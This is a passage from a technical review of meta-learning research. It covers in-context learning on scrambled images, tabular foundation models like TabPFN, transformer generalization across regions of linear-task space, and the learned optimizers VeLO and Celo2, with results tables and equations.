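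On every dataset, the transformer beat this classifier, and VSML beat the transformer by between one and six points. The transformer's result is impressive because it had no built-in rule for learning, but VSML's lead suggests that weight sharing was still useful. Kirsch and colleagues found that changing the number of tasks had little effect on VSML, so built-in structure can evidently replace some of the variety that a transformer needs.

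The test datasets have much in common with the training data. They all have ten classes, and Kirsch and colleagues scaled every image to the same size, standardized its pixel values and scrambled it in the same way. Scrambling also roughly preserves how similar images are to one another. For images with 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three color channels), a random matrix of this kind typically changes the distance between two images by only one or two percent. A learner could therefore do well by giving each image the label of the most similar image it has already seen. This rule would work on digits, clothes or anything else in which members of a class have similar pixels. The comparison doesn't include this rule, so it is hard to tell how much more the transformer learned.

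Another test used ten random images with random labels, repeated throughout the sequence. The transformer scored 100 percent, but it could do this by looking up the label, since the last image had almost certainly appeared among the 99 earlier examples. The LSTM scored only 58.7 percent, so even lookup is not trivial to learn.

The learned method may have transferred to photographs despite the low scores. Two photographs of dogs may have very different pixels, so any learner will struggle to classify photographs from 99 examples unless it already knows something about them. Kirsch and colleagues tested this by passing the images through a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and giving the transformer that network's output in place of pixels. A transformer trained only on MNIST then reached about 45 percent on CIFAR-10. The method did transfer, and much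 of what had been missing was knowledge of what photographs look like, which training on more scrambled digits is unlikely to supply.

### Memory mattered more than parameters

The LSTM did badly despite training on the full 33 million tasks. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this mainly to its smaller memory, meaning what a network can carry forward from the examples to its next prediction. An LSTM must fit this into an internal state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can use the numbers it stored for every earlier image. With the default settings, a transformer has stored about 205,000 numbers by the 100th image (512 for each image in each of four layers). The LSTM in the table stores 512 in total.

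To test the explanation, Kirsch and colleagues varied the memory size in several architectures, including an LSTM they had modified to store a grid of numbers instead of a list. Memory size predicted success much better than parameter count did. Architectures with equal memory learned about equally well, even though their parameter counts were very different.

"A bigger model" is therefore too vague a remedy for failures of in-context learning, since it could mean more parameters or more memory. A transformer's memory grows with the length of its input, so giving it more examples enlarges the memory without adding parameters, and accuracy on the last image rose with longer sequences. The LSTM's memory was more of a limit, because extra tasks couldn't enlarge it and LSTMs with a larger state were harder to train. But recurrent designs have other strengths, such as the LSTMs' better handling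 of long sequences in the Solomonoff experiments.

### How extra tasks can stall training

Training also took longer to succeed with more tasks. On 65,536 scrambled versions of Fashion-MNIST, the transformer's error barely changed for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau, the transformer memorized small biases in the training data, and its error on unseen tasks rose.

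The plateau got longer as the number of tasks grew. Kirsch and colleagues stopped these runs at 50,000 steps, so the transformer generalized only with an intermediate number of tasks. It memorized when there were too few tasks and was still on the plateau at the end of training when there were too many. The stalled runs might have succeeded with more steps, so they don't count against the scale reading, and their final scores don't show that variety is harmful beyond a certain point.

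Using a larger batch, so that the transformer processes more tasks before each update to its weights, averages out some of the noise in the updates and ends the plateau after fewer of them. However, the transformer processes more tasks in total before the plateau ends, so a larger batch saves time only if enough processors can work in parallel. Adjusting the optimizer, Adam, also helped. Adam divides each update by the typical size of the gradient plus a small constant, and the gradients on the plateau were so tiny that the constant made the updates smaller. Reducing the constant shortened the plateau by more than half.

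The most effective remedy was to make the training mix less varied. Kirsch and colleagues used one fixed ordering of the labels for part of each batch, which gave the transformer something easy to memorize. The plateau disappeared, and the transformer still moved from memorizing to general learning, even when the bias towards that ordering was heavy. With 33 million tasks and a 90 percent bias, a transformer trained on MNIST did as well on Fashion-MNIST as one trained on Fashion-MNIST itself.

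Adding new kinds of task can have the opposite effect from adding more tasks of one kind. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers to learn several kinds of mathematical function from examples. A transformer trained only on linear functions took 35,600 steps to leave the plateau. One trained on six kinds of function at once took 1,900 steps, although only a sixth of each batch was linear. Another kind of function, which the transformer had failed to learn in a million steps when trained on it alone, took 2,300 steps in the mixture.

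Kim and colleagues think that the different kinds of function share some structure that is hard to learn, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier. They found supporting evidence that a transformer that had just left the plateau on one kind of function learned another kind faster. They couldn't identify the shared structure, though they ruled out the obvious candidate, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of an item and copies what followed it. A task based on random automata (simple rule-following machines) was an exception, since it shortened the plateaus of other tasks but not its own. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reproduces the shorter plateau in a simplified one-layer model whose tasks partly overlap.

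These results concern how quickly a transformer learns the kinds of task it trains on, so they don't show that it would succeed on a family of tasks held out of training. They do suggest that a lab with a fixed budget could do better by adding new families of tasks than by adding variants of existing ones.

### The same recipe on real tables

Since 2022, researchers have applied this kind of training to tables, such as hospital records or sales figures. The usual task is to predict one column from the others, for example whether a patient has a disease from their test results. For about 20 years, the best tools were gradient-boosted decision trees, a hand-designed method that learns each table from scratch. A tabular foundation model instead learns in context, using the rows with known answers as examples to fill in the missing answers.

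The best-known family of these models is TabPFN. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained TabPFN's second version on around 100 million synthetic tables. To make each table, a program generates a random network of causes and effects and feeds random numbers into its starting points. Small neural networks, decision trees and other functions transform the numbers as they pass along the connections. The program then uses the values at some points in the network as the table's columns and the values at another point as the answer to predict.

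This training included no real tables, yet the model did better on real ones than the hand-designed methods. Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 57 datasets with up to 10,000 rows. For the 29 where the task was to sort rows into classes, they scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest tree-based method at its default settings. With up to four hours of tuning for each method, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822.

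This is a harder test of transfer than going from digits to clothes, because real tables don't come from the program that made the training data. However, the designers knew what real tables are like and included features such as missing values in the training data. They also built the structure of a table into the transformer. Each cell exchanges information with the rest of its row and then with the rest of its column, and the order of the rows and columns makes no difference. As with VSML, it is hard to say how much of the success comes from the variety of tasks and how much from this structure.

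The models have improved quickly. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model with 220 million parameters that accepts up to a million rows, whereas the second version's classifier had 7 million parameters and a limit of 10,000 rows. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, the new model's strongest variant beat the best method that isn't a foundation model in 96 percent of comparisons. On a leaderboard of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), the standard TabPFN-3.5 has an Elo rating of 1,859, compared with 1,626 for TabPFN-3, released four months earlier. That gap means the newer model should beat the older one about 79 percent of the time.

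*TabFM* (2026) presents a model from Google with 400 million parameters, also trained only on synthetic tables. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 outperformed it by 84 Elo points with about half as many parameters, so size isn't the whole explanation. The two models differ in both architecture and training data, and the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

### Where the tabular models fall short

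A more direct test of held-out families is to train on one family of synthetic tables and test on another. *Mitra* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) did this with six families, scoring the models from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. On tables generated by extra trees, a randomized form of decision tree, a model trained on cause-and-effect networks scored 0.751, while a model trained on extra-trees tables scored 0.871. The gap was smaller in the other direction. On tables generated by cause-and-effect networks, the model trained on extra trees scored 0.805 and the model trained on those networks scored 0.830. Transfer was substantial but incomplete, and it depended on which family the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a new family adds most to the training mix when models trained on the existing families predict it badly.

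On real data, the clearest failures involve large tables and unfamiliar groups. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three tabular foundation models with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets. At least one foundation model matched or beat the best conventional method on 70 percent of them. But the foundation models fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows, and on tables where the test rows came from a new group, such as a hospital that didn't appear among the examples. The paper concludes that the foundation models are "not yet fully general".

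Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. In one test, models used examples from other regions to predict whether people in the Southern United States would vote. Across nine models and three datasets, performance generally dropped when the population changed, by 0.003 to 0.060 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Models that did better on the familiar population also tended to do better on the new one.

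Prior Labs responded to the grouping failures by adding more realistic grouped tables to TabPFN-3.5's training data. On grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, the new model matched the best conventional methods. When larger tables were included, tuned conventional networks still led on grouped data, though by less than before. The improvement gives the scale reading only limited support, because Prior Labs also doubled the model's width, changed how it represents each cell and, in some tests, told it which group each row belonged to. Even if the new training data caused the improvement, the developers chose that data knowing which family was missing, so the result is weak evidence that the model would handle the next unfamiliar family any better.

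### Whether the error is levelling off

Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, carried out more than 6,000 training runs with models similar to TabPFN's second version. Performance on real tables was still improving at the largest amount of compute they tried. To get the most from extra compute, they also had to train on synthetic tables with more rows and columns. A laboratory that scaled up the model but kept the same range of tables could therefore see its progress slow for a reason unrelated to architecture.

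*PluRel* (2026) varied the number of tasks directly, training on between 8 and 1,024 synthetic databases, each made of several linked tables. The error fitted a power law plus a constant, the same form as E(N). But when the total amount of data stayed fixed, adding databases eventually made the error worse, because the model was trained on too little data from each one. The test databases came from the same generator as the training ones, so the curve describes error on new variants rather than on held-out families.

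Hog and colleagues used a similar formula but required its constant to be positive, so their fit could not have shown the error going to zero. Even without that restriction, the constant wouldn't establish a ceiling for models on real tables. Whether a patient recovers, for example, depends partly on things that the table doesn't record and that no model can predict from it. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from such things, so a curve that levels off could mean either that the model has reached its limit or that the table contains no more useful information.

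## Transformers trained on part of a space of linear functions

Researchers can calculate the best possible error on some artificial tasks, which they can't do with real tables. The simplest of these tasks are linear functions, which multiply each input number by a fixed weight and add up the results. With weights of 3 and −1, for example, the input (2, 5) gives 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. Each list of weights defines a different task.

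As with the scrambled images, the transformer has to learn each task from examples in its input, and it never sees the weights. Least squares, a textbook method, finds the weights that best fit the examples. If the answers contain no random noise, ten examples are enough to find any ten weights exactly. A transformer that learned this method from some linear functions would succeed on all of them. Each list of weights can also be treated as a point in space, so researchers can measure how far each test task is from the training tasks.

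### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used functions with eight weights and slightly noisy answers, and drew a fixed set of training tasks from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. When the set was small, the transformer behaved like a learner that has memorized the training tasks and assumes every new task is one of them. When the set was large, it came close to ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise and is the best possible method for tasks from that Gaussian. This resembles the shift from memorizing to general learning on scrambled images.

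The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorizing learner below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of weights in each linear function from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only to about 65,000 tasks, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. Enlarging a small transformer raised the threshold, and stronger weight decay lowered it but made performance worse.

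However, the test tasks came from the same Gaussian as the training tasks. The transformer had learned to fill the gaps between its training tasks, but this doesn't show that it could handle tasks from a region that training left out.

### Training on a cap and testing on the far side

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested this by leaving part of the space out of training. Each task was a linear function with ten weights whose squares add up to 1, so every task was a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came only from a cap, which is all the points within an angle φ of a fixed pole. On a globe, a 90° cap around the North Pole is the northern hemisphere, and a 120° cap extends to 30° south. The test tasks came from bands 5° wide, including one around the South Pole.

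The team trained 12 transformers, one for each cap from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and gave them 50 examples per task. Every training sequence used a new task from that transformer's cap, so each run covered about 7.4 million tasks. A shortage of distinct tasks therefore can't explain the failures.

Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it, though those trained on caps of 45° or more had some success outside. For transformers trained on caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and nearly the same at every angle. A transformer trained on the 120° cap did about as well near the South Pole as near the North Pole.

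With noisy answers, the switch moved to about 135°. Goddard and colleagues found similar switches in a classification task and in a small nonlinear network, at angles between 60° and 135°. The angle depends on the problem, but in each case the transformer could succeed without training on the whole space.

### Why the best learner for the cap must fail

The learner with the lowest possible average error on the training tasks is called Bayes-optimal. It starts from the assumption that the task lies in the cap, gives each task there a weight according to how well it fits the examples, and averages them:

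$$\hat w=\frac{\int_{\text{cap}} w\,P(\text{examples}\mid w)\,dw}{\int_{\text{cap}} P(\text{examples}\mid w)\,dw}$$

Tasks outside the cap start with a weight of zero, and no evidence can raise it. On the line from the South Pole (−1) to the North Pole (+1), every task in a 120° cap is at −0.5 or above, because the cosine of 120° is −0.5. Any average of those tasks is also at −0.5 or above, so the squared error for a task at the South Pole is at least 0.25.

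In practice, it would usually be much worse. With many examples and little noise, the average converges to the task in the cap closest to the true one. For the South Pole, that task is 60° away, which gives a squared error of 1, the same as a learner that always answered zero.

The transformers thus succeeded on the far side because they did not fully match the learner that is Bayes-optimal for their training tasks, since that learner would have failed there.

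### How much of the sphere a 120° cap covers

In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator. The amount of surface at angle θ from the pole is proportional to the eighth power of sin θ, so a cap of half-angle φ covers the fraction

$$\frac{\int_0^{\varphi}\sin^8\theta\,d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^8\theta\,d\theta}$$

The table gives this fraction for several caps, along with the smallest angle between any training task and the test band around the South Pole. The last column is the lowest average squared error that a learner that knows the cap can achieve before it has any examples. A learner that knows only that tasks lie somewhere on the sphere has an error of 1.

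| Half-angle of cap | Share of sphere covered | Gap to the farthest test band | Error on first prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 130° | 0.42 |
| 90° | 50% | 85° | 0.93 |
| 105° | 77.9% | 70° | 0.985 |
| 120° | 94.1% | 55° | 0.999 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 40° | 1.000 |

The scale reading and the ceiling reading both describe these results correctly. The transformer solves the farthest test tasks, which are at least 55° from any training task, about as well as familiar ones (third column), which supports the scale reading. But its training tasks had to cover about 94 percent of the space before it could solve the rest (second column), which supports the ceiling reading.

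The last column suggests why the transformer might miss the Bayes optimum. Knowing the 45° cap cuts the first error by more than half, so training strongly favors a network that learns where the cap ends. With a 120° cap, the reduction is about a tenth of a percent, so least squares has almost no extra error, and it happens to work on the whole sphere.

But the saving can't be the whole explanation, because the angle of the switch should then have changed with the number of weights. Goddard and colleagues found that it stayed near 120° even with only three weights, where a 120° cap covers 75 percent of the sphere and familiarity with the cap lowers the first error by about 6 percent.

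Specialization also has benefits. Transformers trained on narrow caps beat least squares on tasks from those caps when they had few examples. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, prove a related result for a simplified transformer whose tasks all vary within a few shared directions. After enough training, the number of examples it needs for a new task grows with the number of shared directions, while a learner without that training needs a number that grows with the total number of input directions. If tasks share 10 directions out of 1,000, the trained transformer could need around a hundredth as many examples. The result covers only new tasks that stay within the shared directions.

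### More tasks against a wider range of tasks

The first 12 transformers had a practically unlimited supply of tasks. To separate the number of tasks from their range, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more. They paired each of the 12 caps with each of ten task counts, from 4 to 2,048, and trained four models for each pair.

The results fell into three regions. Transformers trained on few tasks memorized them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded inside it but failed on the far side. Those trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded in both places. The team counted a model as successful on the far side if its squared error there was below 0.04, which is 1 percent of the largest error possible between two points on the sphere. This threshold is well below the minimum of about 0.25 for the Bayes-optimal learner on a 120° cap.

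The number of training tasks that transformers needed to succeed on the far side depended on the angle of the cap they were trained on. But more tasks couldn't make up for a narrow cap. Transformers trained on narrow caps still failed on the far side with 2,048 tasks, and also with the millions of tasks in the first experiment.

Extra depth didn't help either, since transformers with two, three and ten layers all switched near 120°. This is evidence against the idea that a larger model needs a less varied training set, although ten layers is small and the team varied only depth in this comparison.

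### Inside and outside the unit sphere

The training tasks all had a radius of 1, meaning their squared weights added up to 1. Goddard and colleagues also tested the transformers on tasks at other radii, keeping the cap's angle the same. With caps of about 45° or more, the transformers generalized to smaller radii, where all the weights shrink in proportion. The paper calls this generalizing "beyond the hypersphere", but it claims success only for radii below 1, inside the sphere.

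Testing at larger radii would be useful because least squares works equally well at any radius. If all the weights double, the answers double too, and least squares finds the new weights from the same number of examples. A transformer that succeeded at radius 0.5 but failed at radius 2 would have learned something narrower, such as a procedure that works only while the answers stay within the range covered in training. Success at small radii can't rule out a narrower procedure like this.

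### Directions that training never covers

A theory published in 2026 focuses on the directions the training region covers rather than its size. Its central idea is the span, the set of all tasks formed by scaling training tasks and adding them together. Suppose some training tasks use only the first five weights and others use only the next five. The span then includes a task that uses all ten, even if no such task appears in training, but not one that uses an eleventh.

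*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* proves that, under certain assumptions, a transformer trained on such a mixture succeeds on any task in the span. Outside it, the average squared error is

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$$

where q is the number of directions in the span, θ is the angle between the span and the space that test tasks come from, and σ² is the unavoidable noise. With ten directions and no noise, the error is 2.5 at 30° and 10 at 90°. An error of 10 is what a learner that always answered zero would get.

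The assumptions are strong. The model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from their input, and its weights are the best possible for its training data. The formulas hold in the limit of infinitely many examples per task. The training tasks come from Gaussians centered on zero, each confined to a few directions.

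Under these assumptions, if the model multiplies each input by its answer and averages over the examples, the result approaches the task's weights as the examples accumulate. The model then only has to learn which directions of this average to use. It learns to use those in which the training tasks vary and to ignore the rest, so it misses any part of a new task that lies in an ignored direction.

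The same pattern appeared in small versions of GPT-2, a standard transformer design. They solved tasks in the span, but their error on tasks outside it leveled off near the value given by the formula, however many examples they received. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity* also found the pattern for polynomials and for curves built from cosines. An earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), found something similar when the training tasks came from a single subspace. Some error remained on tasks at an angle to that subspace, even with unlimited examples.

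Goddard and colleagues cite a result from Hill, Eyre and Creager, whose transformers failed on linear functions at right angles to all their training tasks. The theory helps explain this failure because such functions lie entirely outside the span of the training tasks.

But it doesn't explain the switch at 120°. Even the tasks in a 15° cap vary in all ten directions, so the whole sphere is within their span. Given enough examples, the theory's averaging model should therefore handle the South Pole after training on any cap. The actual transformers failed after training on narrow caps, possibly because they had only 50 examples and could learn more complicated methods that depend on the cap. Training on tasks that vary in every direction seems necessary for success across the whole space, but it isn't sufficient.

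Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, worked out the error of a similar simplified model with limited data. Adding training tasks reduced the error when the test tasks resembled the training tasks, but could increase it when the test tasks lay in directions where the training tasks varied little. E(N) may therefore rise over some range of N, so a rising curve doesn't show that the architecture has reached its limit.

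### What counts as growth

For a 90° cap, adding tasks from inside the cap leaves the error on the far side well above zero. A researcher who plotted error against the number of tasks would see the curve level off and might report a limit. Widening the cap to 120° removes most of that error with the same transformer and training method. This supports the scale reading as defined, because the failure disappears as the training distribution grows.

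This point is modest because the researchers knew exactly which part of the space was missing from training. For planning or programming tasks, nobody has a complete list of directions or can say what share of the space a training set covers. All the tasks here are also linear functions with the same kind of input, so they belong to one task family. The results with caps show that a transformer can generalize far beyond the training region within a family, but they are weaker evidence about held-out families.

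Training on more data with more compute, but no more tasks, could even undo the general solution. Cagnetta and Christensen's *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that predicts the next word in artificial documents, each generated from one of a fixed set of topics. The transformer first learned a general method based on counting the words so far. Once the words in the training data far outnumbered the values needed to describe the topics (16,384 values for 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words), it switched to a specialized method that relied on those particular topics, and its performance on new topics got worse. More topics delayed the switch, but Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a sufficiently capable, well-trained network must eventually specialize if the topics stay fixed.

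This is hard to reconcile with the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Above it, their transformers moved closer to the general method as training continued, and a small version still showed no sign of specializing after four times as much training. Specialization above the threshold may be too slow to observe, or some property of gradient descent may prevent it. The same uncertainty applies to the caps. Goddard and colleagues report that their models had converged, but a larger network or a better optimizer might still learn where the 120° cap ends, and would then fail on functions from the far side of the sphere.

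*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) offers a way to look for early signs of this. The method has a trained transformer generate its own answers without any starting examples, then calculates which task would have produced them. Repeating this many times shows the range of tasks implicit in the transformer's predictions. For linear functions, the method confirmed both the threshold and the tendency of some transformers to generalize early in training and specialize later. For a transformer trained on a 120° cap, it could show whether the range covers the whole sphere, and whether it shrinks towards the cap as training continues.

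## VeLO and Celo2, learned optimizers trained with very large and very small compute

Like the transformers trained on a narrow cap, a learned optimizer has to handle tasks outside the range it was trained on. Each of its tasks is to train a particular network, and training the optimizer on large networks takes too much compute, so it has to work on networks far larger than any it saw in training. Google's VeLO (2022) relied on scale, using an enormous amount of compute and thousands of varied tasks. Celo2 (February 2026) relied on built-in structure and trained on four tiny tasks. Celo2 succeeded on a language model larger than VeLO could handle, but this may not be due to structure alone, because people made Celo2's job easier by choosing its step size for each new network.

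### From gradients to updates

The gradient tells an optimizer how quickly the error rises as each parameter increases. The simplest optimizer, SGD, moves each parameter in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t$$

Here θ is the parameter, g is its gradient and η is the step size, also called the learning rate. Adam averages the gradient over recent steps and divides that average by the gradient's typical size. As a result, a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about η at each step, however small the gradient is, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves.

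VeLO and Celo2 both build on an earlier design for the small network that replaces such a formula, which Moudgil and colleagues describe. For each parameter, the network takes in 39 numbers, including the gradient, the parameter's current value and running averages over short and long periods. It outputs a direction d and a magnitude m, and the parameter changes by

$$\Delta\theta=\lambda_1\,d\,e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

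where both λs are fixed at 0.001. The small network has only 197 parameters of its own, and it handles every parameter of the larger network in the same way. It can therefore run on a network of any size, though it won't necessarily train that network well.

The outer loop has to find good values for those 197 parameters. Both projects used evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to the optimizer's parameters, trains a practice network with each altered version, and shifts the parameters towards the changes that gave lower error. The alternative is to work backwards through every update to calculate how each parameter affected the final error, but this calculation becomes very noisy over thousands of updates. VeLO's outer loop adjusted the parameters only after each practice run finished, while Celo2's adjusted them every 50 steps, which takes much less compute.

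### What 4,000 TPU-months bought

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained VeLO using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute (a TPU is Google's AI chip). They trained it to optimize networks including image classifiers, transformers, recurrent networks and other learned optimizers, with random variations in size, data and numerical precision.

There was already evidence that this kind of breadth helps. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a learned optimizer on subsets of a collection of about 6,000 tasks and found that larger subsets gave much better results on held-out tasks from the same collection. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) reports that even a much simpler method, a learned list of settings to try in order, needed more than 100 training tasks to get close to its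 best performance.

VeLO also learned more of the update rule. A recurrent network took in statistics about each weight matrix, along with the current error and the fraction of training completed, and generated the weights of a smaller network that made the updates. VeLO could therefore set its own step sizes, which differed by up to a factor of a million between parts of the networks it trained.

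On 83 fairly small test tasks, VeLO always beat Adam with a tuned learning rate. On more than 85 percent of them, a single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs of a hand-designed optimizer, each with different settings. VeLO did well on some kinds of network it hadn't been trained on, such as object detectors.

VeLO's performance began to drop at around 500 million parameters. Moudgil and colleagues put the limit at 600 million. VeLO fell behind tuned Adam on a 650-million-parameter vision transformer (a transformer that processes images). On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer. It also did badly on reinforcement learning and on training runs longer than 200,000 steps, neither of which was part of its training.

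On the scale reading, VeLO may have failed on large models because it trained on too few large networks. Metz and colleagues note that only a few of its training tasks used networks at least 5 percent as large as a 500-million-parameter model. Adding bigger networks might have fixed the problem, but the training already used a very large amount of compute. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) also disputed VeLO's benefits, finding that it was not consistently better or faster than hand-designed optimizers and that its results depended on the number of training steps the user specified in advance.

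### How Celo2 makes an update

Celo2 first updates its running averages for every parameter. For each weight matrix, it rescales them to a standard size and passes them to a network with two layers of eight units. The network outputs one proposed change per parameter, so its output for a weight matrix is also a matrix.

The next step, orthogonalization, comes from a hand-designed optimizer called Muon. A matrix of changes to a layer is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. Orthogonalization makes the strengths roughly equal, so a change with strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another ends up with about the same strength in both.

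Celo2 then normalizes the result by dividing it by its root mean square, a measure of its typical size. If the numbers are 3 and −4, their root mean square is 3.54, so they become 0.85 and −1.13. The numbers 300 and −400 would become the same two values. The learned network therefore can't control the overall length of the step, so it can't wreck an unfamiliar model by making every change a hundred times too large.

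If U is the matrix after orthogonalization, the full update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{U}{\mathrm{rms}(U)}-\eta_t\,\alpha\,\theta_t$$

The last term is weight decay, with strength α. A person chooses the peak value of the step size η, and a standard schedule raises η to that peak and then lowers it. In the language models, Adam updates the parameters that represent individual words.

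Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 for 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO used about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, although the chips were different. Celo2's four meta-training tasks were to train small networks to classify images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, all shrunk to 8×8 pixels, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. To get more variety from these tasks, the researchers multiplied the network's parameters by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. This technique, called task augmentation, exposes the optimizer to gradients of very different sizes.

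### Results on language, images and games

In the largest test, Celo2 stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than Celo2's training tasks. Celo2 reached a lower error than both VeLO and a tuned AdamW (Adam with weight decay).

Moudgil and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in Celo2's training. Celo2 again beat the other two optimizers, and it reached VeLO's final validation loss (the error on data held back from training) in about half as many steps. VeLO should have had an advantage, because its training had included vision transformers and ImageNet images. On three Atari games, Celo2 roughly matched tuned AdamW, while VeLO got stuck at much lower scores.

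Celo2 was trained on tiny images and then applied to language and games, but its only inputs are gradients, parameter values and running averages. These may look similar across the tasks once Celo2 has rescaled them, so the tasks may differ less for the optimizer than they appear to. The results are still strong evidence that an update rule learned from a few small tasks can transfer very widely.

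A comparison with Muon suggests that the learned part of Celo2 contributes little. Moudgil and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters using Muon, which orthogonalizes a running average of the gradient, and using a version of Celo2 that differed only in orthogonalizing the output of its learned network instead. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but its final validation loss was 3.3559, almost the same as Muon's 3.3564.

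### What the ablations credit

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to measure how much that part matters. Moudgil and colleagues ran most of their ablations on a language model with 30 million parameters, using a simpler version of Celo2 without orthogonalization. The language model trained with this version had a validation loss of 3.812.

| Change to the recipe | Validation loss | Increase |
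|---|---|---|
| No task augmentation | 4.417 | 0.605 |
| Four units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 | 0.316 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 | 0.149 |
| Separate magnitude output for each parameter | 3.900 | 0.088 |

Removing task augmentation hurt performance about four times as much as removing output normalization. Augmentation adds variety to the training tasks, so the most important ingredient in this test was a form of task diversity that takes little compute. That doesn't fit well with the idea that Celo2 shows structure matters more than scale.

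Normalization helped only when Celo2 also trained with it. Adding it afterwards gave a loss of 3.992, slightly worse than leaving it out. Normalization may matter more on larger models, where an optimizer that sets its own step lengths has more chances to go wrong. The ablations can't settle this because they used models with 30 million parameters, far smaller than those on which VeLO failed. Orthogonalization improved results at 124 million parameters, but the simpler version without it was stable at that size.

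Language modeling was also not a completely new test for Celo2. Moudgil and colleagues compared layer sizes, normalization methods and other choices by the loss each produced on a language model. Celo2's learned network had no practice on language, but its designers knew how well each choice worked there, so in Chollet's terms the language tasks were new to the system but not to its developers.

### Whether structure beat scale

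The biggest difference between the two optimizers may be how their step sizes were set. VeLO set its own in a single run, whereas Moudgil and colleagues tried seven values for Celo2, between 0.00001 and 0.001, and kept whichever gave the best final result. The best value was 0.000464 for the language model with 30 million parameters and 0.00002 for the one with 1.3 billion, a 23-fold drop. The batch size also changed, so model size may not account for all of the drop.

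A person therefore solved part of the generalization problem for Celo2, possibly the hardest part. An earlier version, Celo, also learned its step-size schedule, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for its failure on large tasks. VeLO also benefited from human help. Many of its runs on a language model with 100 million parameters broke down because the numbers inside the model kept growing, and Metz and colleagues made training stable by adding weight decay. A fair comparison would either let people adjust VeLO's step size too or make Celo2 use one step size everywhere.

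Learned step sizes can sometimes transfer from small tasks to larger ones. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) restricts the optimizer to weighted combinations of past gradients but lets it set the overall size of each update. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each. The optimizer then trained a small language model for 100,000 steps and reached a validation loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. But the Adam baseline used default settings, Adam also trained some of the layers in the learned optimizer's run, and the target models were much smaller than those on which VeLO failed.

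Results from an earlier optimizer, STAR, also suggest that structure helps. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) reports that STAR, which has built-in stabilizing features, generalized to new problems after training on a single Fashion-MNIST task. But VeLO did better than STAR on the 83 small test tasks. Structure can evidently help an optimizer generalize from few training tasks, but a broader mix might still add something, and Moudgil and colleagues didn't try one with Celo2.

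### Better training on the same four tasks

In July 2026, a method called ELO produced large gains without adding tasks or changing the optimizer's design. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that ordinary meta-training wastes compute because every practice run starts from a new random network, so the optimizer gets plenty of practice at early steps but too little at later ones, where long runs tend to fail.

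ELO saves the practice network at its lowest error and starts most later runs from a saved network. In one comparison, raising the share of these restarts from 10 to 90 percent extended the latest training step the optimizer practiced on from 5,153 to 91,221. Frequent restarting by itself made meta-training unstable, so Huang and colleagues have the learned optimizer first imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually shift to reducing the practice network's error directly.

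They applied ELO to Celo2 and to a plain learned optimizer without normalized output, using the same four datasets of 8×8 images. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet validation images that a vision transformer classified correctly after training with each optimizer.

| Optimizer | Ordinary meta-training | With ELO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learned optimizer | 32.10 | 75.15 |
| Celo2 | 75.86 | 76.42 |
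| AdamW (hand-designed) | 74.03 | |

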